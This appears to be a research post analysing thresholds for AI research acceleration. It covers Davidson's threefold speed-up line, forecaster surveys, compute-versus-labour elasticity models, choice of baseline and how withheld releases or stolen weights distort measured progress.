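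The remaining factor is how long safeguards take to build. Suppose a developer is three years away, at its usual pace, from a model that needs much stronger security, and the security takes 18 months to build. If the pace doubles, the security is ready just in time. If it triples, the model arrives after a year, six months before the security is ready. If the security takes only nine months, a threefold pace leaves three months to spare. If the security takes 18 months and the developer is only 18 months from the model at its usual pace, any acceleration means the model arrives before the security is ready.

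The largest speedup that leaves this developer enough time for safeguards is the time until the dangerous model would arrive at the usual pace, divided by the time needed for safeguards. That number differs between developers, and it falls as a developer gets closer to a dangerous model.

The best argument for measuring pace is that nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is. Davidson notes that new capabilities are hard to predict and test for. A developer that can't tell how far it is from danger may still notice that it is approaching faster. Some harms also come from the pace itself. A company with safe models could gain power faster than regulators could respond, and whistleblowers might not have time to speak up. These are good reasons to monitor acceleration, but they don't show that it becomes dangerous at three times the usual pace.

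### Late warnings and sudden jumps

The 18-month warning can come too late even if progress accelerates smoothly, because it measures an average. If a developer's pace doubles every year, it might rise from 1.1 to 3.2 times the baseline over 18 months. The average would only then reach 2, which triggers the warning, and the pace would already have passed the danger line of 3. Davidson's six-month version works better here because the warning would come when the pace was about 2.4 times the baseline, roughly four months before it reached 3 times.

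A sudden jump is harder to detect. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, which scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. A gain of that size used to take about six months, so Anthropic's progress over those two months was about three times as fast as before. But if the company had kept to its usual pace in the surrounding months, its average would have been only about 1.2 times the old pace over 18 months and 1.7 times over six, too low to trigger either version of the warning.

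One jump doesn't prove that progress has accelerated for good, and Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released afterwards, scored close to the old trend. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting point. The trend became 1.86 times as steep if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as steep if it began with Opus 4.6.

Davidson expects acceleration to be gradual, but he added the test of research tasks in case it isn't. A developer can run this test on a new model before most of its staff have used it. However, the test measures only what AI can do alone, so it could miss a model that fails most of the tasks but still saves researchers a great deal of time if they correct its mistakes. A developer could make the tasks easier, but then more models that hardly affect the pace of research would pass. The trial with a few employees would measure AI's help more directly,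 though it would show a change in their productivity rather than in software progress.

### Why three?

The choice of three looks less special when set beside other multiples. For a developer that normally halves its training compute every 12 months, they work out as follows:

| Pace of software progress | Time to halve training compute | Gain in a year | Time for an eightfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
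| Usual | 12 months | 2-fold | 36 months |
| 2× | 6 months | 4-fold | 18 months |
| 3× | 4 months | 8-fold | 12 months |
| 5× | 2.4 months | 32-fold | 7.2 months |
| 10× | 1.2 months | 1,024-fold | 3.6 months |

The yearly gain grows quickly, but the arithmetic gives no reason to choose threefold over another multiple. In his 2023 talk, Davidson used a tenfold pace to illustrate the danger, but he wanted developers to act once the pace had doubled.

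Developers might never reach a much higher threshold. Davidson reports that many economists expect bottlenecks to limit the benefit of extra thinking labour, and that the extreme version of this view caps the speed-up at two or three times. If that is right, a line at five, like OpenAI's, or at ten would never be reached, and a pause at two might delay the benefits of AI to prevent a runaway acceleration that would not have happened anyway. But if the economists are wrong, a line at ten would leave very little time to react, because at that pace a developer measuring its progress every two months would make an eightfold gain in less than two periods.

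Under Davidson's proposal, a developer should already pause at twofold, so the choice between twofold and threefold matters less than it seems to. The threefold line is his reason for the pause. Measurements may also be too imprecise to tell the two apart. METR's plausible range for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, Infobae reports, though the estimate covered aggregate progress rather than software alone.

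A threefold threshold leaves room for a warning and is low enough to matter even if bottlenecks are severe. It is harder to defend because a twofold pace isn't clearly abnormal. Epoch AI's findings on reasoning models suggest that a new method can double the pace of progress.

### What forecasters expected

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how likely a threefold acceleration was and what it might lead to. They asked 8 people they called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and 10 superforecasters, who had excellent records in general forecasting.

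Survey participants were asked whether effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. To compare an old model with a new one, they had to consider how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model, assuming about three months to adapt those methods. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models performed equally well, based on the models' economic value.

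This test is more demanding than Davidson's because it concerns aggregate progress. Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year covers the same six years. Tripling that pace means growth of about 43,000-fold (35 cubed) a year. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, software progress would have to average about 4.3 times its usual pace for two years.

The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought that compute growth was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

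The survey then asked how specific evidence would change these forecasts. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Both groups' forecasts would have changed little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

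The groups disagreed most about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme outcomes, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for every outcome, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the superforecasters' estimates remained low.

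Their reasons reflect the dispute over pace and level. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Knowing the pace therefore did little to settle whether the result would be catastrophic.

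There were only 18 participants, so another group could easily have produced different medians. METR says that the experts were not a representative sample, that some participants seemed to understand the definitions differently, and that answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. It treats the results as only suggestive.

Later forecasts address somewhat different questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. Kwa's February 2026 model, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation in about 2032. If Davidson is right that a threefold pace requires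 AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks, developers would probably reach that pace somewhat before near-full automation. If AI assistance is enough, they could reach it much earlier.

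## How computing power changes the speed-up from the same AI

How soon a developer reaches a threefold pace also depends on its computing power. Suppose the same AI model lets researchers at two companies write and check code ten times as fast. One company has spare chips, so its researchers run many more experiments. At the other, experiments already wait for chips, so faster coding mostly makes the queue longer.

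Experiment compute, the computing power a developer spends on research trials, is a major input to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of models it released.

### A formula for research output

Economists use a constant-elasticity production function to work out how much an output grows when one of its inputs grows and another doesn't. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

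*R* = [*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *K*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

- *R* is research output, measured against its level before the AI arrived.
- *L* is research labour, from people and AI together. It starts at 1, so *L* = 10 means ten times as much labour.
- *K* is experiment compute, which also starts at 1.
- *a* is labour's share. At the starting point, 1% more labour adds *a*% to research output.
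- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The symbol ρ (rho) is only a shorthand that depends on σ.

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research however much labour there is. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so enough careful thought can make up for missing experiments. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *R* = *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*), and research has no cap, although doubling labour alone less than doubles research.

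In Whitfill and Wu's model, the pace of software progress depends on *R* raised to a power λ (lambda), which is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The pace also depends on how advanced the algorithms already are, because new ideas may become harder to find. The example below sets λ to 1 and compares the pace just before and just after the AI arrives, so the algorithms are the same in both cases.

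Suppose AI multiplies research labour tenfold and experiment compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is equivalent to adding the time spent on labour to the time spent on experiments. If a developer used to spend half its research time on each, labour now takes a tenth as long, so the total falls to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time and software progress is 1.8 times as fast. If labour used to take 80% of the time, the total falls to 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28, and progress is 3.6 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, the two speed-ups are 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 and 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3.

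So if the elasticity is 0.5, one developer crosses a threshold set at a threefold speed-up and the other doesn't, even though the same AI gives both ten times the labour. If we instead assumed a λ of 0.5, all four speed-ups would shrink to their square roots, and none would reach the threshold.

Labour's share differs between developers partly because they have different amounts of compute. If the developer with a share of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5 had four times as much experiment compute for the same staff, its experiments would take a quarter as long, and labour's share of the total time would rise to 0.8. The same AI would then speed the developer up 3.6 times instead of 1.8 times.

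Actual shares are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer spends its money as effectively as it can, labour's share equals the fraction of the research budget spent on labour. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a share of one third, ten times the labour would make software progress only 1.4 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. But the estimate also counts the cost of final training runs, so labour's share of research alone may be higher.

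An older guess is consistent with this. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought ten times the compute might make the programme five times faster. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, that implies a share of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labour, so ten times the labour would only double the pace.

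### Running the AI takes compute too

The example so far ignores the computing power that the AI itself uses. AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose the AI takes half of a developer's experiment compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a labour share of 0.5, research would go at 0.95 times its pace without the AI, so the developer would do better to run less AI. A developer with ten times as many chips and the same number of staff would use only a twentieth of its experiment compute to get the same extra labour. Its research would go about 1.7 times as fast as without the AI, even if its labour share were no higher.

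Developers have begun to spend heavily on AI labour. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, each researcher's use would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. A company that can't afford as much would get less labour from the same model.

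*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how computing power changes the speed-up from the same AI. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip supplies on those tasks. If a developer's AI can do many tasks but its chips can run only a few copies, there are too few copies to do all the work, so people keep doing some of those tasks.

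Suppose AI can do three quarters of research tasks. With the elasticity between tasks that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, a developer whose chips supply as much labour as its human staff doubles its research capacity. If the chips supply ten times as much labour as the staff, capacity grows about ninefold. So even the tenfold labour gain in the earlier example depends on the developer's computing power as well as on the AI model.

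Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, so these gains are closer to the *L* in Whitfill and Wu's formula than to the pace of progress. Putting them into that formula shows that compute can affect the speed-up in two ways, through the amount of labour and through the labour share. With an elasticity of 0.5, a developer with double the labour and a labour share of 0.5 speeds up 1.3 times. A developer with nine times the labour, and a labour share of 0.8 because it also has more chips for experiments, speeds up 3.5 times.

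### How much compute limits research

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute can probably replace labour quite easily. An elasticity of 2 would mean that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by 2%. The data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

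The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments close to the size of the developer's largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The elasticity in this version was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

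For a developer with a labour share of 0.5, ten times the labour would make software progress 4.6 times as fast under the first version and no faster under the second.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The assumption also fits poorly with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

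The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. At 0.89 and a labour share of 0.5, the AI in the example speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.9, just below the threefold threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

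Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that computing power for experiments is a severe bottleneck on AI research. Among the fields of software they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though not as proof that labour can't replace them. They also note that software libraries and coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing explosive progress.

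Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They argue that, at that value, AI that improves its own software would stall before becoming ten times as efficient.

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that, with a labour share of 0.5, the manufacturing figure would cap software progress at about six times its current pace, even with unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers. He finds any cap below ten times implausible because he expects AI labour to learn much more from the same compute. He thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would make the cap about 32 times or higher.

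Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to automated AI research. The estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also let a developer run more experiments on the same chips, whereas a factory's machines stay the same when its workers improve.

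A sceptic can answer that experiments have to grow along with the models. Davidson responds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. This is good evidence against an absolute limit, but it doesn't show that algorithms would improve three times as fast if only labour increased.

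For a threefold threshold, however, the two sides are closer than they seem. Their elasticities imply very different caps, but similar effects from ten times the labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with labour's share at 0.5 | Speed-up with labour's share at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 3.6× |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 2.4× | 5.1× |
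| 0.83 (the low end of Davidson's range) | 2.8× | 5.8× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 6.3× |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 4.6× | 7.7× |

When the elasticity is between 0.7 and 1, labour's share changes the result more than the elasticity does. Developers with different shares would get different speed-ups, however the dispute about an intelligence explosion is resolved.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for experiments because experts disagree so widely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

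Such a survey could help establish labour's share but would probably reveal little about the elasticity. With a labour share of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would make research 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, a difference no manager could reliably detect. With ten times the labour, research would be 1.8 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 3.2 times as fast at the higher one.

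### Overall progress and feedback

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt estimated how AI labour would affect overall progress. He considered AI as useful to a company as having its employees work ten times as fast, and he assumed that software normally accounts for two fifths of progress.

If compute doesn't hold research back at all, software progress is ten times as fast and overall progress is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6 times as fast. If a shortage of compute removes half of the gain, software progress is 5.5 times as fast and overall progress is 2.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's central guess was 3.2 times. The same AI could therefore be above or below a threshold of tripled overall progress, depending on how much compute limits research.

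All three figures would exceed a threshold set at doubled aggregate progress, but Greenblatt also suggests a rule of thumb that gives a lower speed-up: take the square root of the labour gain. This matches the production function with an elasticity of 1 and a labour share of 0.5. If the square root is the speed-up in software progress, software progress becomes 3.2 times faster and aggregate progress 1.9 times faster, just short of doubling.

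Greenblatt prefers to describe AI by its effect on labour because overall progress depends on factors outside the model, such as how scarce compute is. Under his definition, the company can also spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, which partly adjusts for differences in budgets. His measure therefore describes what a model can do better than a measure of overall progress would, but it is a worse guide to how fast a particular developer is moving.

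Compute also affects whether a speed-up keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to increase research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and that doubling it again at the same pace takes about twice the research effort. A 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

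They estimate the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The authors think staff overestimated the gain, so the true average is probably lower. But they expect the figure to rise, and an average over more than a year could hide a much larger effect from the latest models.

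The 15% refers to total research effort, so a developer with a labour share of 0.5 would need each point to add about 30% to its research labour, while one with a share of 0.8 would need only about 19%. A developer with plenty of experiment compute could enter a self-sustaining acceleration with AI that would be too weak to start one at a developer with less.

Tadepalli's simulations, which ignore any shortage of experiments, produced such an acceleration in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. In 80% of cases, the limiting factor was how quickly AI labour becomes cheaper to run, rather than how many tasks AI can do.

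Large developers may benefit from feedback in two further ways. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. New algorithms may bring larger gains at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that progress in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

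### Multiples and absolute pace

A developer with a higher speed-up multiple can still fall further behind one with a lower multiple. For example, suppose a small developer's effective compute used to double every year, and AI triples that pace to three doublings a year, which is eightfold growth. A large developer's effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and now grows 27-fold. The large developer has sped up only 1.5 times, because its compute now triples three times a year instead of twice.

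A threshold set at a threefold speed-up would apply to the small developer but not to the large one, even though the large one's lead is growing. If the small developer starts with a tenth of the large one's effective compute, it has about one thirty-fourth a year later. To stop falling further behind, it would have to reach almost five times its original pace.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 1,000 times the large developer's current effective compute. The time each developer needs to get there is as follows:

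| Developer | Yearly growth, before and after | Speed-up | Time to the dangerous model at the old pace | Time at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2-fold, then 8-fold | 3× | 13.3 years | 4.4 years |
| Large | 9-fold, then 27-fold | 1.5× | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |

The large developer is the more urgent danger because it reaches such a model more than two years earlier, when nobody has experience with one. If the necessary safeguards take three years to build, the large developer would have finished them just in time at its old pace. With the speed-up, it reaches the model almost a year before they are ready, even though its speed-up is far below threefold. The small developer still has more than a year to spare.

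The small developer's acceleration also matters, because it brings the dangerous model forward by almost nine years and could leave a government that expected 13 years to prepare far from ready. But by the time the small developer built its model, the large developer's would have existed for a while, and other people might have built defences against it. The small developer could still be the greater danger if it had weak security or kept its work secret.

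A tripling might also be a sign of a feedback loop, but if labour and compute are complements, a fixed stock of chips will cap a developer's speed-up.

### Stolen models and extra chips

A developer can also gain capabilities without doing the research. If the small developer stole the large one's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), it could close a tenfold gap in a day. Closing that gap at its old pace would have taken more than three years, and nobody could have foreseen the jump by measuring its research.

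A thief with few chips could still misuse a stolen model, for example to help plan an attack, but it couldn't run enough copies to speed up research much. A state with large data centres might get a bigger speed-up than the model's own developer. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, an owner with a labour share of 0.5 speeds up 1.8 times, while a thief with four times as much experiment compute per researcher speeds up 3.6 times. If the owner waited until its own research had tripled in speed before strengthening its security, it would leave this model without the stronger security, even though the model could more than triple the thief's research speed. The security around a model should therefore depend on what the best-equipped likely thief could do with it.

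Buying chips can have a similar effect without any theft. Suppose the owner in this example already has ten times the research labour and then quadruples its experiment compute. Its software progress rises from 1.8 to 5.7 times the original pace with the same AI. Without AI, the extra compute would have raised the pace to only 1.6 times the original. So AI now multiplies the developer's pace by 3.6, compared with 1.8 before the purchase. If the elasticity were 1, AI would multiply the pace by 3.2 both before and after.

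A developer could increase its computing power for research within days by moving chips from serving customers, without waiting for new data centres. The speed-up factor measured last quarter would then no longer be accurate for that developer.

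## How baselines and training practices differ between developers

A developer's speed-up also depends on the past pace used as the baseline. If two companies improve their models at the same rate today, the one with the slower baseline has the larger speed-up.

### Four baselines

Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average growth in effective compute of the world's leading models between 2018 and 2024 as its baseline. Davidson's threefold threshold uses a developer's own software progress in 2020–23, and OpenAI's fivefold threshold uses the time such progress took in 2024. Anthropic now uses both the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI and the pace it would currently expect without that help.

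Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough comparison of these periods. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score of any model rose by 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024, and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. Scores from before December 2021 are too sparse to use, so the table below uses 8.3 points a year as a stand-in for both older baselines. For 2024, it uses the rise in OpenAI's own best score that year, about 16.5 points from GPT-4 to o1.

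Suppose a developer's models now gain 25 points a year. Its speed-up would be as follows:

| Baseline | Points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 8.3 | 3× |
| 2020–2023 | 8.3 | 3× |
| 2024 | 16.5 | 1.5× |
| Fastest extended pace without significant AI help, if AI's help became significant in April 2024 | 8.3 | 3× |
| Fastest extended pace without significant AI help, if AI's help became significant in late 2025 | 15.5 | 1.6× |

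This developer has either tripled its pace or sped up by half. Under Anthropic's current baseline, which figure applies depends entirely on a judgement about when AI began to help significantly. The choice of baseline matters even more for higher multiples. Five times the old pace is about 42 points a year, while five times OpenAI's pace in 2024 is about 82.

Index points are also an imperfect unit. *General capability* compares them to IQ points, whose size depends on modelling assumptions. An IQ increase from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100, and gaining twice as many index points a year needn't mean twice as much progress. The problem is worse for older baselines, because early models have few benchmark scores and Epoch's estimates for them are very uncertain.

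### The break of 2024

Epoch found the change of pace using the 17 models, out of 149, that had the world's highest score when they came out. Two straight lines fitted their scores best when split at 8 April 2024, and scores rose 1.85 times as fast after that date. When Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data, 90% of the speed-ups fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times. Two lines usually fitted better than one, but Epoch didn't try a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

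Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Its April 2026 report adds that models also began to use more compute while answering. These changes all happened within a few months, so the causes are hard to separate.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, just after Epoch's range for the break, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch's later report suggests that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores as well as a faster trend. The earlier analysis required its two trend lines to meet at the break, so a jump in late 2024 could have made the estimated date too early. Progress may also have sped up before reasoning models, for some other reason.

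AI was probably not doing much of the research by then. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that AI sped up any researcher at a leading company before the coding models of late 2025, which came at least 18 months after the break. This is one person's impression, based on anecdotes, but it fits the limited abilities of models in early 2024.

Epoch AI's central estimate of the speed-up is 1.85-fold, which would not quite have reached a twofold threshold. But Epoch also calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That is a 2.3-fold speed-up, which would have exceeded the threshold.

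Other benchmarks give lower figures. Epoch found that progress on METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, accelerated by only 40%, in October 2024. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, though Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The measured acceleration therefore ranges from none to more than a doubling, depending on the benchmark.

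Anthropic's current test and Davidson's warning sign both require AI to be a plausible cause, so if Popst is right, neither would have been triggered in 2024.

After such a break, a developer also has to decide whether to update its baseline. If it keeps the old one, a doubling means about 17 points a year, which the leading models nearly reached with little automation. If it adopts the faster pace, a doubling means 31 points a year, and AI could speed up progress a great deal before anyone had to act.

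The faster pace may not last, either. Popst argues that developers have been scaling up expensive training methods from a very low starting point. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising its total compute by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses half the total, another tenfold increase would require 5.5 times as much total compute. If progress slows for this reason, a baseline from 2024 and 2025 will be too high for later years.

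### Developers without a comparable past

A new developer has no earlier pace of progress to compare with its current one. Thinking Machines first appears in Epoch's table in July 2026, with two models that score about 150, which was the highest score in the world when OpenAI's GPT-5 reached it in August 2025. Thinking Machines can't use its own progress in 2020 or 2024 as a baseline, and it may never make three generations of models without significant help from AI. To calculate a speed-up, it would have to use another company's history or estimate how fast it would progress without AI.

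Meta does have a history of releases, but its pace of improvement has varied a great deal. On Epoch's index, its best score rose by about 14 points a year from the first LLaMA model in February 2023 to Llama 3.1 in July 2024, then by about 6 points a year until Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model of a new series, which scored almost 20 points more than Llama 4.

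Meta's pace was more than three times its pace just before Llama 4, but only 1.4 times its pace in the period up to Llama 3.1. Muse Spark was about six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading model of the time, and roughly level with the best model of five months earlier. These scores have wide margins of error, and they can't show how much AI contributed to Meta's research. But a company recovering from a poor year could cross a threefold threshold without automating its research or catching up with the leaders.

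Followers can also improve quickly by using what others have already found. They can read published research, build on models with public weights, or train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Their efficiency gains can then be far larger than the leaders'.

Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released four months later. The two models scored almost the same on the index, 146.9 for Grok 4 and 146.1 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

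By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 estimates put software progress for leading models at about 8.4-fold a year, or only about twofold in four months. One pair of models can't establish how fast followers generally improve. Both compute figures are rough, and Grok 4 may have used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. The index may also overstate the ability of the Chinese model, which could complete tasks only about half as long as Grok 4 could, according to METR's time horizon measure. Even so, a 120-fold difference is too large to treat as a measure of how quickly Moonshot's own researchers were making discoveries.

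Catching up affects the threshold in two ways. If AI speeds up research at the leading companies, their followers may speed up too, even if they automate nothing themselves. A follower that catches up with the leaders will probably slow down, because it has fewer discoveries left to copy. Automation could then double the pace of the follower's own research while its overall progress hardly speeds up.

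Leading companies also catch up with each other. In May 2025, Anthropic's best model was about 4 points behind the highest score on Epoch's index. In June 2026, its Claude Fable 5 took first place. Anthropic's best score had risen by 19.5 points and the highest score by 15.4, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Claude Mythos Preview might have jumped on Anthropic's own index because Anthropic had simply caught up, or because it had made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

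METR's later study also found that results depend on the comparison group. According to Bot Mutiny, METR calculated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as the company's own earlier scores, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae reports that METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

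### Hidden models and favourable tests

A developer can change its apparent pace by changing when it releases models. Suppose a developer gains 15 points every year and releases each model as soon as it is ready. It then starts to hold models back, and a year later its best released model is six months behind its best internal one. Outsiders see a gain of only 7.5 points that year and conclude that progress has halved.

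An assessor can also make the opposite error and measure a speed-up that didn't happen. Suppose the company has always released its models six months after finishing them, and the assessor calculates the baseline from those releases. If the assessor then adds the latest internal models, the last year seems to contain 18 months of progress. The assessor would calculate a speed-up of 1.5 even though research hasn't sped up.

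Unreleased models affected the estimates for Anthropic. The company reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz argues that with only the public models, one could still claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. An outside assessor without access to the internal models would have missed some of the best evidence. Comparing models by the date their training ended would avoid these errors, but companies would have to disclose the dates.

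The choice of tests also affects how much a developer appears to speed up. Suppose a developer concentrates its training on coding and triples its pace of progress there, while its models improve at the old rate in everything else. Its overall pace doubles on an index that gives coding half the weight, but is only 1.4 times as fast on one that gives coding a fifth. Another developer that made equally rapid progress in scientific writing might show no acceleration on either index.

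Epoch found its clearest signs of acceleration in mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately improved their models in both fields, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR gave a similar caveat about Anthropic, saying the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

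It can be hard to tell whether a difference comes from the tests or the comparison group. Todd noticed that Mythos was far above the trend on Anthropic's index, but that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. He guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding tasks. A reader replied that both figures came from Anthropic's data, and that the outside estimates had only converted them to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. If so, Mythos was far above the trend for Anthropic's models but on trend for the industry, and the mix of tests had little to do with the difference.

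### AI inside the training process

Anthropic's other baseline is the pace it would currently expect without AI's help. This could suit a new developer, which has no past pace to compare against, but it is usable only if someone can describe how the developer would work without AI.

Other models already do a lot of work in training a reasoning model. They can write practice problems and grade answers that no simple program can check, and the developer trains the new model on the results. Reinforcement learning itself needs a model to produce the attempts.

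Suppose a training run needs ten million graded answers, and a person would take five minutes to grade each one. Grading them all by hand would take more than 800,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for over 400 people. A developer without AI would probably not hire that many people, and would instead use fewer graded answers, limit itself to problems that a program can check, or train its models in some other way. Nobody knows how good those models would be. The current method might not work at all without AI, in which case the pace "without AI" would be the pace of a method that nobody has developed.

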